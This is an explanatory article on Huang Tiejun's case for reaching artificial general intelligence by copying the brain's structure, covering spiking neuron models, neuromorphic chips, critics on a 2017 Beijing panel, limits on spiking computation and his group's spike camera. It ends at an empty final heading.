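# Huang Tiejun's early case for artificial general intelligence by copying the brain

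## What did Huang Tiejun propose, and when?

Huang Tiejun is a computer scientist at Peking University who argued, in essays, papers and talks between 2014 and 2019, that the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to copy the brain. AGI means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Huang also calls it "strong AI", and often adds that such a machine would be aware of itself. He proposed reproducing the brain's cells and connections in electronics and training the resulting machine. He expected intelligence to appear, and left explaining how it works until afterwards. He named this method imitationalism, and called the machine a neurocomputer in English and a brain-like machine in Chinese.

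Huang came to the subject from engineering. He was born in 1970, studied computer applications and industrial automation in Wuhan, and finished a doctorate in pattern recognition in 1998, according to *Tiejun Huang*, a profile on his Peking University laboratory's website. He researched computer vision and video coding (compressing video for storage and transmission), and later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

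### From a 2014 idea to a 2019 survey

Huang himself gave the date of 2014, while speaking on a panel at the Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference in Beijing in May 2017. The panel discussed whether AGI would come from deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, or from some other route. According to the transcript, 活动家's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), Huang told the audience that in 2014 he had suddenly realised that a technical route to AGI existed. He said it might not be the only one, but that pursuing it was the thing most worth doing in his life.

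That is a recollection from three years later, but the dates of his publications fit it well. He published an essay in *China Reading Weekly* on 7 January 2015 on whether humans could create a super brain, and another in *Guangming Daily* on 6 December 2015 on the present and future of brain-like machines. In 2016 he published a short English article on brain-like computing and a long Chinese review, *Research on multimedia technology 2015*, with Shi Luping, Tang Huajin and three others. In the review, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2016) surveyed two decades of work on brain science, chips and models, and conceded that the field was still far from industrial use.

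Huang put the case to an international audience in 2017, in an English paper that reused part of an earlier Chinese survey by the same six people. In 2019 he published a fuller technical account in Chinese, *Brain-like Machine*, with Yu Zhaofei of Peking University and Liu Yijun of Guangdong University of Technology. They reviewed existing hardware and asked what brain-like machines might eventually compute.

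On the 2017 panel, Huang said he now seldom used the word "brain-like" because people who heard it thought of copying human functions and emotions. He preferred "neuromorphic computing", by which he meant precise imitation of the neural network itself. By 2019, he and his colleagues were using "brain-like" again, specifying that they meant likeness of structure. Huang told the 2017 panel that explaining his whole argument would take up the entire session, and according to 活动家, he referred the audience to four articles on the China Computer Federation's public account.

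### Neurons, spikes and two kinds of network

The proposal depends on exactly what one copies from the brain. A neuron is a nerve cell that signals electrically. Its branches, the dendrites, collect current from other neurons and carry it to the cell body, where it changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels out along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is the junction between one neuron's axon and another's dendrite. A spike arriving at an excitatory synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage towards the threshold, while one arriving at an inhibitory synapse lowers it.

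The simplest model that Huang and colleagues describe, the integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the membrane as a capacitor that leaks. Its voltage u follows the equation

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

where I is the incoming current, R the neuron's resistance, u_rest the voltage at rest, and τ a constant that sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. Once u exceeds the threshold θ, the model neuron emits a spike and u drops to a reset value below θ. Suppose the current is steady. The voltage then climbs towards u_rest + R I. If that level lies below θ the neuron stays silent for good; if it lies above, the neuron fires at regular intervals, and more often as the current grows. Two weak inputs that would each fail alone can set off a spike if they arrive close together, before the first has leaked away. In a spiking neural network, a network of such units, the timing of signals therefore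 carries information.

The artificial neural networks of deep learning do without this. Their units descend from a 1943 model in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as an all-or-nothing logical switch. A typical modern unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes on a single number. The equations of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who measured how a nerve cell's voltage changes during a spike, are far closer to biology. Huang and colleagues treat these equations as the standard mathematical model of a biological neuron, with integrate-and-fire as an approximation that takes less computation.

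Huang and his co-authors put the human brain at about 10^11 neurons, of several hundred types, and some 10^14 synapses. By their estimate, simulating a network that large in real time would take about 100 copies of Sunway TaihuLight, a leading Chinese supercomputer, even with the integrate-and-fire model. Much of the difficulty is communication, because a conventional computer moves data between separate memory and processor, whereas a brain sends enormous numbers of tiny messages in parallel. Counting each spike between two neurons as one step along a link in a network, they estimated that the brain was about ten times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of the day. This is why Huang was interested in new hardware and considered running neural networks as software on ordinary computers a stopgap.

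### Map, build, train

The first of the three steps in Huang's programme is to map the brain. Researchers examine brain tissue with microscopes and electrodes to produce a blueprint. The blueprint includes a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections, but it must also describe what each type of neuron and synapse does to the signals it receives. Huang and colleagues judged that mapping faced no insurmountable technical obstacle, since the brain, however intricate, is a physical structure of limited complexity. They pointed to an American programme, begun in 2016, to reverse-engineer one cubic millimetre of cortex, and to a team that in January 2019 reported imaging a whole fruit fly brain at nanometre scale in three days.

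These were real advances, but they were a long way from the goal. The fly's brain has a little over 100,000 neurons, roughly a millionth as many as a human brain, and researchers still have to trace the wiring through the images and measure how the cells behave. Huang and his co-authors allowed about twenty years for mapping the human brain.

On the 2017 panel, Huang argued for taking the design from nature because evolution amounts to training on a vast scale, with the Earth's environments as the data. In his account, those environments acted on living things from the single cell onwards, and the structure of the cortex is the result. If he is right, anyone who copies that structure gets the result of the training without having to repeat it.

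In the building step, engineers turn the blueprint into a machine made of neuromorphic devices, electronic components that behave like neurons and synapses. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design at the California Institute of Technology, began imitating neurons in analogue circuits in the 1980s, and by 2019 several large neuromorphic systems were running. The figures below come from Huang and colleagues.

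| System | Developer | How it produces a neuron | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | Stanford University | Analogue circuit of 340 transistors | 1 million per board |
| TrueNorth | IBM | Digital circuit | 1 million per chip |
| BrainScaleS | Heidelberg University | Analogue circuit on a silicon wafer | 4 million on 20 wafers |
| SpiNNaker | University of Manchester | Software on about a million small processors | 1 to 10 billion, in theory |

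SpiNNaker comes closest to the brain in size, with at most a tenth as many neurons as the human brain. One spike may have to reach thousands of neurons, and a packet that listed every destination would be too long. A SpiNNaker packet therefore carries only the address of the neuron that fired. Each router along the way looks up that address in a table and copies the packet in the directions listed there. Because the routers store the connections, the packet stays at 40 bits.

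SpiNNaker's neurons are still programs, however, and Huang wanted devices that compute through their own physics. Such devices would be truly random, and he and his co-authors call it an open problem whether a machine made of them could go beyond the limits of a Turing machine, the abstract model Alan Turing used in 1936 to define what any computer can calculate. Their case draws on Wolfgang Maass, who proved that a finite spiking network can imitate any Turing machine. His construction encodes a string of bits b₁, b₂, … as a difference in timing between two oscillating circuits, equal to the sum of the terms bᵢ · 2^(−i−c), where c is a constant. Maass held that spiking networks are more powerful than Turing machines, partly because their inputs and outputs can be any real number.

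Every extra bit halves the difference in timing that the network has to register, so a long string requires more precision than any physical device has. Huang and his co-authors count noise among the strengths of spiking hardware, citing work in which it helps a network search for solutions or estimate probabilities. But noise would also blur the fine timing that Maass's construction relies on. The proof shows that spiking networks are in principle at least as capable as computers, but it gives little reason to expect a real machine to be more capable than that.

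The last step is to train the finished machine, which has sensors through which the environment can stimulate it and a body with which it can act on things and interact with others. Training should produce intelligent behaviour. Huang saw Turing as a forerunner because Turing had suggested in 1950 building a machine that resembled a child's brain and then educating it. The machine would learn physically through changes in its synapses. In one well-studied mechanism, which Bi Guoqiang and Poo Muming described in 1998, a synapse grows stronger if spikes repeatedly arrive just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if they arrive just after.

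The idea also had small working precedents. From the 1980s the American biologist Gerald Edelman developed Darwin, a series of simulated nervous systems. The versions of 2005 to 2007 had about 50 brain areas, 100,000 neurons and 1.4 million synapses, and his group had them work through mazes as a rodent would to study how spatial memory forms. Football robots built on the same approach won all five of their games against a Carnegie Mellon University system that used classical AI. Still, training is the least developed part of Huang's plan. Huang and colleagues describe the chips in detail, down to the layout of data packets, but they give no curriculum for a brain-sized machine and no way to test whether a failure came from bad training or a bad copy of the brain.

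Huang put understanding after the three steps because he thought it was harder than building, and he expected research on the finished machine to speed up research on the brain.

On 1 September 2015, between Huang's two newspaper essays, Beijing's science and technology commission announced a brain research programme. Its computing half followed much the same sequence as Huang's plan: simulate the structure, approximate the devices, surpass the function. Peking University's part of the programme was on vision.

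### Imitationalism among the schools of AI

In the 2016 review, Huang and colleagues presented his method, which they then spelled "imitationism", as an addition to four established schools of AI. Symbolism treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by logical rules. Connectionism builds networks of simple units that learn. Behaviourism looks for intelligence in how a system senses its surroundings and acts on them, and has little to do with the school of psychology of the same name. Statisticism, their name for the machine learning approach, fits models to data. Imitationism would copy the brain's structure, approximate its components, and surpass its intelligence mainly through learning, with little programming by hand.

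The five schools overlap more than the list suggests. In 2019 Huang and colleagues named only three schools, leaving out statisticism, and summed up connectionism as the view that the brain's intelligence comes from a neural network, so building an artificial one will produce intelligence. Imitationalism rests on the same inference and pushes it to the extreme. An ordinary connectionist borrows the general idea of a network and then picks units and layers to suit the task. Huang wanted to take the units, the wiring and the spikes from biology too, leaving as little as possible to the designer. He also drew on behaviourism, since his training step requires a body and an environment.

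On the 2017 panel, Huang said that he supported deep learning and thought neural networks and big data were the right general direction, but that what sort of network to use was still an open question. He expected strong AI to differ markedly from the systems of the time but to have a necessary connection with them.

The label spread a little. In July 2019, camel (2019), a writer for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, introduced brain-like computing to general readers as imitationalism, in contrast to the same four schools. The article, *摩尔定律失效下,类脑计算为什么成为下一代关键技术?*, promoted it mostly for its energy efficiency. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while a computer that simulates one uses more than 8 million.

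## Why build a brain before understanding it, and how did others answer?

It is common to think that engineers cannot build an intelligent machine until scientists have explained intelligence. In 2019 Huang and colleagues called this back to front, because it makes one problem wait for the solution of a harder one. They described the mechanism behind consciousness as an ultimate question for humanity, and a self-aware machine with a human-like brain as a major challenge for engineering. The argument has five steps:

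1. Intelligence is a function of the brain's structure, chiefly the network of neurons in the cortex.
2. That structure is finite, so researchers can map it.
3. A machine with the same structure, and with parts that work like neurons and synapses, will develop similar functions when people train it.
4. Explaining intelligence is harder than copying the structure that produces it.
5. So engineers should not wait for a theory of intelligence before they build.

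Huang defended the link between intelligence and brain structure mainly by pointing to human beings. At the May 2017 panel in Beijing, the moderator read out six things that the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee thought big data and deep learning could not provide: reasoning across fields, abstraction, knowing why as well as what, self-awareness, a sense of beauty, and emotion. According to the transcript published by 活动家, Huang replied that people manage all six, so machines could too. When another panellist doubted that anyone would accept a robot's affection as real, Huang said that our own feelings are only a product of nerve pulses. For anyone who thinks the mind is physical, this is a good argument that some machine could be intelligent, but it does not favour a copy of the brain over any other design.

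The disagreement about mapping the brain is mostly over dates. Huang and his co-authors allowed about twenty years for the human brain and cited a 2016 international workshop whose participants hoped to map the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset brains within ten. In *China AI-Brain Research*, a 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues did not expect a full map of the human brain soon. They counted more than 1,000 types of neuron, while Huang's group counted several hundred. But they too found specialists cautiously optimistic that a complete map would come eventually.

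### Glue, flutes and aeroplanes

Huang's examples of building without a theory were glue, the flute and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. People used glue long before chemists could explain adhesion, and played flutes long before physicists could describe a vibrating column of air. Huang and colleagues added deep learning, whose engineers know the structure of their networks and get good results but cannot fully explain why the networks work. On this view, engineers did not need that explanation to design the networks, and finding it is the next problem to solve.

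The examples show that a working thing can come before its theory, but they are weaker support for a project of the size Huang had in mind. A flute maker hears at once whether a hole is in the right place and can easily replace a spoiled bone. Deep learning engineers can measure a network's errors on each batch of data and adjust the weights to reduce them. In both cases, quick feedback largely makes up for the lack of a theory. Someone who spends twenty years mapping a brain before building it gets very few tries.

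Both Huang and his critics used the aeroplane as an example. When Wilbur and Orville Wright first flew under power in December 1903, aerodynamics was immature, and designers had no reliable theory of how much lift a given wing would produce. This supports Huang's case for building before understanding, but the brothers did not succeed by copying a bird. Their 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, so that autumn they built a small wind tunnel in Dayton, Ohio, and tested some 200 model wings in it. They borrowed from birds the idea of twisting the wings for balance, but used an engine and propellers instead of flapping.

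The wind tunnel was useful because the Wrights already knew what to measure. They treated lift, drag and control as separate problems, and could study the first two on models small enough to hold in one hand. That was a modest theory, and nobody in 2017 had a similar list of problems for intelligence. Huang could fairly answer that this is why he wanted a close copy, since it is safer to keep every feature when you don't know which ones matter. But then the Wrights are the wrong precedent, because their success is better evidence for picking out a few principles and measuring them.

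### How much of the brain must a copy keep?

A simulation can't copy every detail of the brain, so Huang chose to copy it down to the level of neurons and synapses. Huang and colleagues wrote that once the simulation reaches a certain precision, one can hope that it will process information and behave much as a brain does, but they gave no figure for that precision.

Hannas and colleagues thought that copying only neurons and their connections would miss much of what happens in a brain, including firing rates, system-wide rhythms, chemicals outside the synapses, and links between the cortex and deeper structures such as the thalamus and hippocampus. In their account, the wiring affects what a brain can compute but does not determine it, and knowing the wiring is not enough to predict behaviour.

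Some items on this list should not worry Huang. Firing rates and rhythms are things a network does, so an accurate copy would produce them too, and a map of the whole brain would include the thalamus. The chemicals are a harder problem, because they change how neurons respond and a wiring diagram does not show them. Some of the research that Huang and colleagues cite also links these chemicals to learning. In one model, dopamine, spike timing and noise together form the basis of learning from reward, so a machine with perfect wiring but no counterpart to dopamine might fail to learn. In another, CaMKII, a molecule important for changes in synapses, speeds up learning.

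The choice of neuron model raises the same question. Huang and colleagues credit the Chinese physiologist Zhang Xiangtong with discovering in 1952 that dendrites are electrically excitable, and add that synapses on them may finely adjust how readily a neuron fires. An integrate-and-fire model neuron has a single voltage and no dendrites. We can't tell from the anatomy whether these differences matter for intelligence.

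The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that a nervous system can be hard to simulate even with a complete map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of its 302 neurons in 1986, and by Hannas and colleagues' count it was the only animal with a complete one until 2020. When Huang was writing, more than thirty years after the diagram was published, nobody had turned it into a simulation with the worm's full range of behaviour. Huang's programme would have supplied some of what was missing, since he wanted to measure what each type of cell does as well as map the connections. Still, given how difficult 302 neurons have been, twenty years looks short for copying the human brain's 100 billion.

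Huang's texts allow the reply that understanding a part is much easier than understanding the whole. Hodgkin and Huxley could write their equations without a theory of what nerve impulses were for. Huang and colleagues ask for this kind of knowledge, down to the physics and chemistry of neurons and synapses, so they were not proposing to build a brain without understanding its parts. If physiologists can measure what dopamine does to a cell, engineers can include that in the blueprint too.

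Builders can also judge a copy by its behaviour. In 2009 Henry Markram's team in Lausanne made a detailed simulation of a column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 10,000 neurons and tens of millions of connections. The simulation produced gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm that Huang and colleagues describe as something only biological networks had. This is a success for copying structure, but the test is easy because quite simple networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons can also produce fast rhythms. The result therefore does not show that all of the simulation's detail was necessary, or that it was enough for anything like thought.

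Even with a harder test, builders whose copy behaves wrongly would know that something is missing, but not what. To find out, they would have to change one feature at a time and see what each contributes, and that knowledge is a good part of the theory Huang hoped to postpone. His argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Engineers may be able to start without a theory of intelligence, but at some point they need to know which features of neurons matter for it.

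### The panel in Beijing

Huang faced several of these objections at the 2017 panel, where he sat with five other researchers from universities and companies. Luo Jiebo, a computer vision researcher at the University of Rochester and an adviser to Tencent, said that people who wanted to fly had always tried to make their machines flap, but the Wrights' aircraft flew without flapping. As a modern example, he cited ResNet, an image-recognition network with more than 150 layers, which works even though he was sure the brain contains nothing like it. The moderator, Shan Shiguang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then asked Huang whether copying the brain would limit machines to human performance, when software already recognised faces better than people did.

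Huang answered with the example of a fly, which has about a hundred thousand neurons and can take off, chase and dodge, whereas an aeroplane needs a runway and makes one simple kind of movement. He accepted that aircraft are powerful and that engineers can get a long way by imitating part of an animal, as they did with wings. But he objected to people who ruled out deeper imitation on those grounds. According to 活动家's transcript, he was happy for others to go on making aeroplanes, but wanted someone to make a fly as well.

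The comparison has some force, because Huang was after general intelligence, and a fly copes with many more situations than an airliner does. But it is not evidence that agility requires a copied nervous system. Small quadcopters on sale in 2017 could take off without a runway and hover, and their designers had built them without mapping a fly's brain.

Luo then said that he agreed. He had only meant that imitation should be flexible, not mechanical, and he took Huang to be describing the flexible kind. But this didn't fully resolve their disagreement, because Huang had just called for high-precision simulation of the brain's structure, while a flexible imitator could drop whatever got in the way, as ResNet's designers had.

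Others on the panel doubted the timing more than the method. Yan Shuicheng, who ran the AI institute of the security company 360, said nobody had yet made clear what strong AI was supposed to achieve. He thought that until there were some visible successes, companies should work on narrow AI and leave strong AI to universities, where researchers like Huang were well placed to pursue it. Liang Jiaen, a founder of the speech technology company Unisound, saw more use in systems that beat human experts at one task, as AlphaGo had at Go, than in simulating everything a person can do.

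Chen Baoquan of Shandong University was blunter. He thought that too much discussion of strong AI at that stage might be a waste of time, because researchers first had to work out low-level abilities such as pattern recognition. He later added that anyone serious about strong AI should define this new species before deciding how to make it. This directly challenges Huang's order of work, in which the builders find out what they have made by training it. Chen's demand is reasonable for most engineering, but human intelligence evolved without anyone defining it first.

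Luo, rather than Huang, came closest to being the panel's sceptic about deep learning. He guessed that it could take a machine to the level of a five-year-old, good at perceiving but not at reasoning. He told the audience about his daughter, who grew up in America and did not know that pickles are made from cucumbers until she suddenly worked it out at sixteen. No amount of data on pickles had taught her this. Luo wanted to combine deep learning with explicit stores of knowledge.

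When Chen called for methods that learn from few examples, Huang defended big data. He replied that learning from few examples works only in a system that already has a suitable structure, as people do thanks to evolution. He made a similar point about rare events such as car crashes. Carmakers cannot collect data on many crashes, but they can collect any amount on normal driving, and a system that has learned normal driving well should detect when something is wrong. Yan gave a working example from 360, whose antivirus software kept a vast list of files known to be safe and could then concentrate on the rest.

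The moderator pressed Huang on whether deep learning had limits that no amount of data would remove. Huang said it was no surprise that current models failed at some problems, and that better models might solve them with the same data. This was a large concession, because if better networks and plenty of data are enough, copying the brain is only one way to find a better network and has to compete with the networks that engineers design. Huang expected copying the brain to win because he thought brain-like networks have richer dynamics. A child doing sums uses far more energy than the few transistors that could do the same job, he said, but the child's network can also produce a flash of insight. He offered no measurement of how much biological detail such insight requires.

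### Borrowing principles from the brain

Many Chinese scientists who wanted AI to learn from the brain did not want to copy it neuron by neuron. Hannas and colleagues reviewed twelve documents by leading researchers in the area, including Huang's 2019 paper, and several of the others put principles first. Zeng Yi, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu wrote in 2016 that machines should reproduce human cognitive functions through principles inspired by the brain, and eventually surpass human intelligence. Huang had much the same goal but started from the brain's structure rather than its functions.

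Poo Muming, who helped discover how spike timing changes synapses, set out a fuller programme with five colleagues in the journal *Neuron* in 2016. They wanted to map the brain at a middle scale, the circuits that link particular kinds of cell, and thought this could happen within two decades, about as long as Huang allowed for a complete map. But they expected to learn the logic of cognition in the same period, and to pass their findings on to AI designers piece by piece: how the brain prunes its synapses, how feedback runs between regions, and how short-term memories become long-term ones. A Chinese Academy of Sciences project in Shanghai, with a budget of 600 million yuan over ten years, had a similar aim. Zhang Xu and two colleagues wrote that its goal was to find out how groups of particular cell types work together, rather than to describe every connection and all the activity of every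 nerve cell.

Researchers who borrow principles can test each one separately in an ordinary neural network and keep it if it helps, without waiting for the whole map. But they may pick the wrong principles, or the brain's abilities may depend on many features acting together, none of which does much alone. In the second case, only something like Huang's copy would work. Poo's own view of the field gives Huang some support. In 2019 Poo compared brain science to physics at the start of the twentieth century, when most of the important discoveries were still to come. If that is right, finding the principles may take a long time.

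Public money went to both approaches. Beijing's 2015 brain research programme, whose computing half followed much the same order as Huang's plan, set nine research tasks. According to Huang and colleagues, the city wanted four shared platforms, including one for analysing and simulating the brain and another for neuromorphic devices. It also wanted a brain-like processor, a machine-learning processor, a complete brain-like computer, and advances in perception, self-directed learning and natural conversation. Huang and colleagues name Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip as one of the programme's main results. The 2017 version had about 40,000 neurons and ran both brain-like spiking networks and the artificial networks of deep learning.

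The national government's science plan of July 2016 put understanding the brain at the centre, whereas Huang would have left it until last. The plan described brain research as one body with two wings. The body was the study of the brain's cognitive principles, and the wings were brain disease and brain-inspired computing. Hannas and colleagues speculate that this formula was modelled on the city of Beijing's programme, which paired brain-inspired computing with medicine. If so, the national plan changed the order of priorities.

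The CSET researchers noted in 2020 that some of the Chinese scientists involved believed this work might someday lead to AGI, but they found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent. They expected researchers to reproduce more of the brain's features slowly and piecemeal. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) described five possible paths to general AI without ranking them, and wrote that nobody knew for certain how advanced AI would come about. One path was to reverse-engineer a human brain on the assumption that intelligence will emerge, which is essentially Huang's proposal.

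Some others held similar views by then. According to Hannas and colleagues, Gao Wen, who directed the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, doubted that conventional AI would become general and was moving towards brain-inspired methods. They also put Huang's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence first on their list of Chinese institutions pursuing general AI through brain-inspired research. They credited the academy with achievements including Wudao 2.0, a large model that they compared to OpenAI's GPT-3.

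## What did his group do with spiking neurons, and how does the spike camera work?

In their writing on the theory of spiking networks, Huang and his co-authors mostly reviewed other people's results. His own group at Peking University built an artificial retina, which Huang and colleagues described in 2019 as the "eye" of the brain-like machine. The integrate-and-fire neuron is the basic unit of the theory and the model for each pixel of this camera.

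Suppose a steady current drives such a neuron, which has a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, and resets to rest after each spike. If the input R I would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts, the voltage above rest grows as 20(1 − e^(−t/20)), with t in milliseconds, and reaches 15 when e^(−t/20) has fallen to a quarter. That takes 20 ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 36 times a second. Doubling the current cuts the interval to about 9 milliseconds, a third of its previous length, because the charge has less time to leak away.

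### Can a spiking network do more than a computer?

*Lower Bounds for the Computational Power of Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Maass, 1996) shows how a spiking network can imitate a Turing machine. It replaces each of the machine's tapes with two stacks, which are lists that give access only to their top item. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the machine's current position, and the other holds the symbols to the right. The network stores the bits of each stack as a delay between two circuits that fire at the same rate.

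In suitable units, the stack 1, 0, 1 is stored as a delay of 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8, or 0.625. The network puts another 1 on top by halving the delay and adding 1/2, which gives 0.8125, the delay for 1, 1, 0, 1. To remove that 1, the network checks that the delay is at least 1/2, subtracts 1/2 and doubles the rest. This lets a fixed number of neurons store a list of any length.

Maass assumed neurons without noise. If the longest delay is 10 milliseconds and the stack holds 50 bits, the network has to tell apart delays that differ by about 10^−17 seconds, even though a single spike lasts a millisecond or more. Maass had already shown in *On the Computational Complexity of Networks of Spiking Neurons* that a network with limited timing precision can do no more than a Turing machine with a limited tape. Maass and Orponen went further in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*,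 proving that any reasonable kind of analogue noise, however small, reduces such a network to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A finite automaton can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in texts of arbitrary length.

A laptop is a finite automaton too, since its memory is finite. Maass showed in *On the computational power of noisy spiking neurons* that even very unreliable neurons can reliably run a many-layered network of simple logical units, so noise doesn't make spiking hardware useless. These results put spiking networks roughly level with ordinary computers and remove the main reason to think they are more powerful.

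The second half of Maass's 1996 theorem does go beyond Turing machines. If connection strengths can be any real numbers, a finite network can compute any function from bit strings to bit strings, including functions that no computer can compute. The network reads the answers from an infinite table, which Maass encodes in the digits of a single connection strength. Engineers can't use this, because someone would first have to know all the answers and then set that connection with infinite precision.

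The true randomness of neuromorphic devices, which Huang and colleagues considered somewhat important, is a weak reason to hope that the devices can compute more than a Turing machine, because adding fair coin flips to a Turing machine doesn't let it compute any new functions. Huang and colleagues were definite that human brains surpass Turing machines in one sense, because human brains invented limits. They wrote that a Turing machine treats 1 and 0.1111… as different numbers, produced by different machines, and cannot discover that they are equal in the limit.

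In binary, 0.1111… equals 1, though neither a machine nor a person would ever reach 1 by writing out the digits one by one. People prove the equality with a short argument. If x is 0.1111…, then doubling it gives 1.1111…, which is 1 + x, so x is 1. A computer can carry out the same steps on symbols, and computer algebra programs routinely sum infinite series like this one. Computers do have a related limit, since no program can decide for every pair of digit-printing programs whether they define the same number, but Huang and colleagues give no reason to think that people can.

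### Noise as a way of sampling

Noise interferes with Maass's stacks but is useful for another kind of computation. *Neural Dynamics as Sampling* (Buesing, Bill and colleagues, 2011) showed that under some conditions the random firing of a spiking network amounts to drawing samples from a probability distribution. Each neuron represents a yes-or-no variable and counts as "yes" for a fixed time after it fires. The main condition is that each neuron's readiness to fire matches the odds of a "yes", given the states of the other neurons.

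Suppose those odds are 3 to 1 and a neuron stays on for 20 milliseconds after it fires. It should wait a third of that time on average, or 6.7 milliseconds, before firing again. The neuron is then on three-quarters of the time, which matches the 3 to 1 odds. An observer can therefore read the network's estimate by measuring the fraction of time each neuron is on.

Much of this theory comes from Maass's institute at Graz University of Technology, and Huang's group reviewed it rather than discovered it. Yu Zhaofei, Huang's co-author in 2019, contributed to it before he joined Peking University. He started from synaptic sampling, a Graz theory that treats learning as a random search. Each connection drifts in the direction that raises the expected reward, while noise also changes it at random, so the network eventually spends most of its time in settings that earn rewards.

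This search is slow. Yu, Kappel and colleagues (2016), in *CaMKII activation supports reward-based neural network optimization through Hamiltonian sampling*, explained how the molecule CaMKII could speed it up. Yu was then at Tsinghua University and worked with Maass and others in Graz. CaMKII stays active for tens of seconds after a signal, and in their model this gives each connection momentum, which carries it across flat regions where the plain search stalls. They simulated networks of 100 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons that had to steer a cursor to a target without seeing it. Averaged over five runs, the networks with momentum learned faster and reached the target more often. The result is an interesting guess about what CaMKII is for, but the simulated networks were far smaller than a brain.

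### From the fovea to a pixel

The Peking University group began its own project with the fovea, the small central part of the retina that gives primates their sharpest vision. According to Huang and colleagues, the group modelled the fovea's cells and circuits in detail in 2015 and 2016, with support from Beijing's brain programme, and proposed a way to encode video as spikes. By early 2018 it had a working chip.

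*A Retina-inspired Sampling Method for Visual Texture Reconstruction* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes how the spike camera imitates the centre of the fovea, where one light-sensitive cell connects through one intermediate cell to one ganglion cell. The ganglion cell fires once it has received enough input. Each pixel of the camera works like one such chain of cells.

*1000× Faster Camera and Machine Vision with Ordinary Devices* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the spike camera's circuit. Light falling on a photodiode produces a current, which steadily lowers the voltage across the diode. When the voltage reaches a set threshold, a comparator flips, the circuit stores a spike, and the voltage returns to its starting level. The chip reads its 250 rows of pixels one after another, at 100 nanoseconds a row, so it reads each pixel every 25 microseconds, or 40,000 times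 a second. It outputs a 1 if the pixel has stored a new spike and a 0 if not. By comparison, cells in a primate's retina fire on average at most a few dozen times a second, according to the group.

Software recovers the brightness from the gaps between spikes. If a pixel takes a time Δt to collect the fixed amount of light φ, the average brightness during that time is φ/Δt. A pixel that fires every 10 ticks of 25 microseconds, or every 250 microseconds, produces 4,000 spikes a second. If the light doubles, the interval halves to 5 ticks and the rate rises to 8,000. The relation is this simple because the designers left out the leak. A leaky pixel would also never fire in dim light.

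An ordinary video camera exposes its pixels for a fixed time in each frame. At 30 frames a second with an exposure of 3 milliseconds, it records nothing for 30 of every 33 milliseconds and blurs together whatever happens in the other 3. In an event camera, which also imitates the retina, a pixel sends a signal only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set amount. Event cameras are fast and produce little data, but they send almost nothing when the scene is still, and reconstructing a full picture from their output is hard. The spike camera records both still and moving things. Zhu and colleagues also showed how to convert its spikes into the signals an event camera would have sent, by looking for jumps in the logarithm of the interval between spikes.

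### Noise, blur and data

The 40,000 hertz in the group's papers is the rate at which the chip checks its pixels. A pixel in dim light produces a new measurement much less often. With a fortieth of the light in the example above, it would fire 100 times a second, and a car moving at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 28 centimetres between spikes.

Very bright light causes a different problem, because the chip can register only one spike per pixel at each reading. Once a pixel spikes at every reading, the chip cannot detect any further increase in brightness. Just below this limit, its scale is coarse, because spikes two readings apart mean half the brightness of spikes one reading apart. When spikes are 100 readings apart, a difference of one reading changes the estimate by only about 1%.

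Even steady light produces uneven intervals, because photons arrive at random. In *An Efficient Coding Method for Spike Camera using Inter-Spike Intervals*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that the recorded intervals fit a gamma distribution, as theory predicts if a pixel fires after receiving a fixed number of photons. If that number were 100, the intervals would typically vary by about 10%. *A Robust Visual Sampling Model Inspired by Receptive Field* (2022) examines rounding error and noise, using recordings of black paper under different light to study the noise.

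Averaging over many spikes reduces noise but blurs anything that moves. Zhu and colleagues compared the two basic methods on recordings that included a disc spinning at 2,000 revolutions a minute and a quiet office. Using single intervals gave moving objects a clear outline but lost fine detail. Counting spikes over a window of up to 512 ticks, about 13 milliseconds, brought out detail in still scenes but blurred motion. A third method, in which each pixel's threshold adapts to its recent firing, gave better pictures of still scenes than simple counting but also blurred fast motion.

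In 2022, Huang and colleagues compared the spike camera with a conventional one, using a beam splitter to give both the same view. The spike camera's pictures scored higher on contrast and on entropy, a measure of how much information an image carries. But the contrast scores differed by at most about 1.5%, and random speckle can raise both contrast and entropy. The advantage in entropy was nearly as large for still scenes as for moving ones, so the test is weak evidence of how well the camera handles high-speed photography, which the group designed it for.

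The camera also produces a lot of data. The chip has 400 × 250 pixels and outputs one bit for each pixel at each tick. That makes 4 billion bits a second, which matches the 476 megabytes a second that Dong and colleagues reported, and a minute of recording fills more than 28 gigabytes. Dong's group compressed the data by predicting each interval from earlier ones or from neighbouring pixels and storing only the rounded error. According to a review, *Neuromorphic Vision Data Coding* (2024), this shrank their test recordings by an average factor of 23 to 53, depending on how much accuracy they gave up. The camera's format loses some of the efficiency of real neurons, which fire only when there is something to signal.

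### A fan, a laser and later cameras

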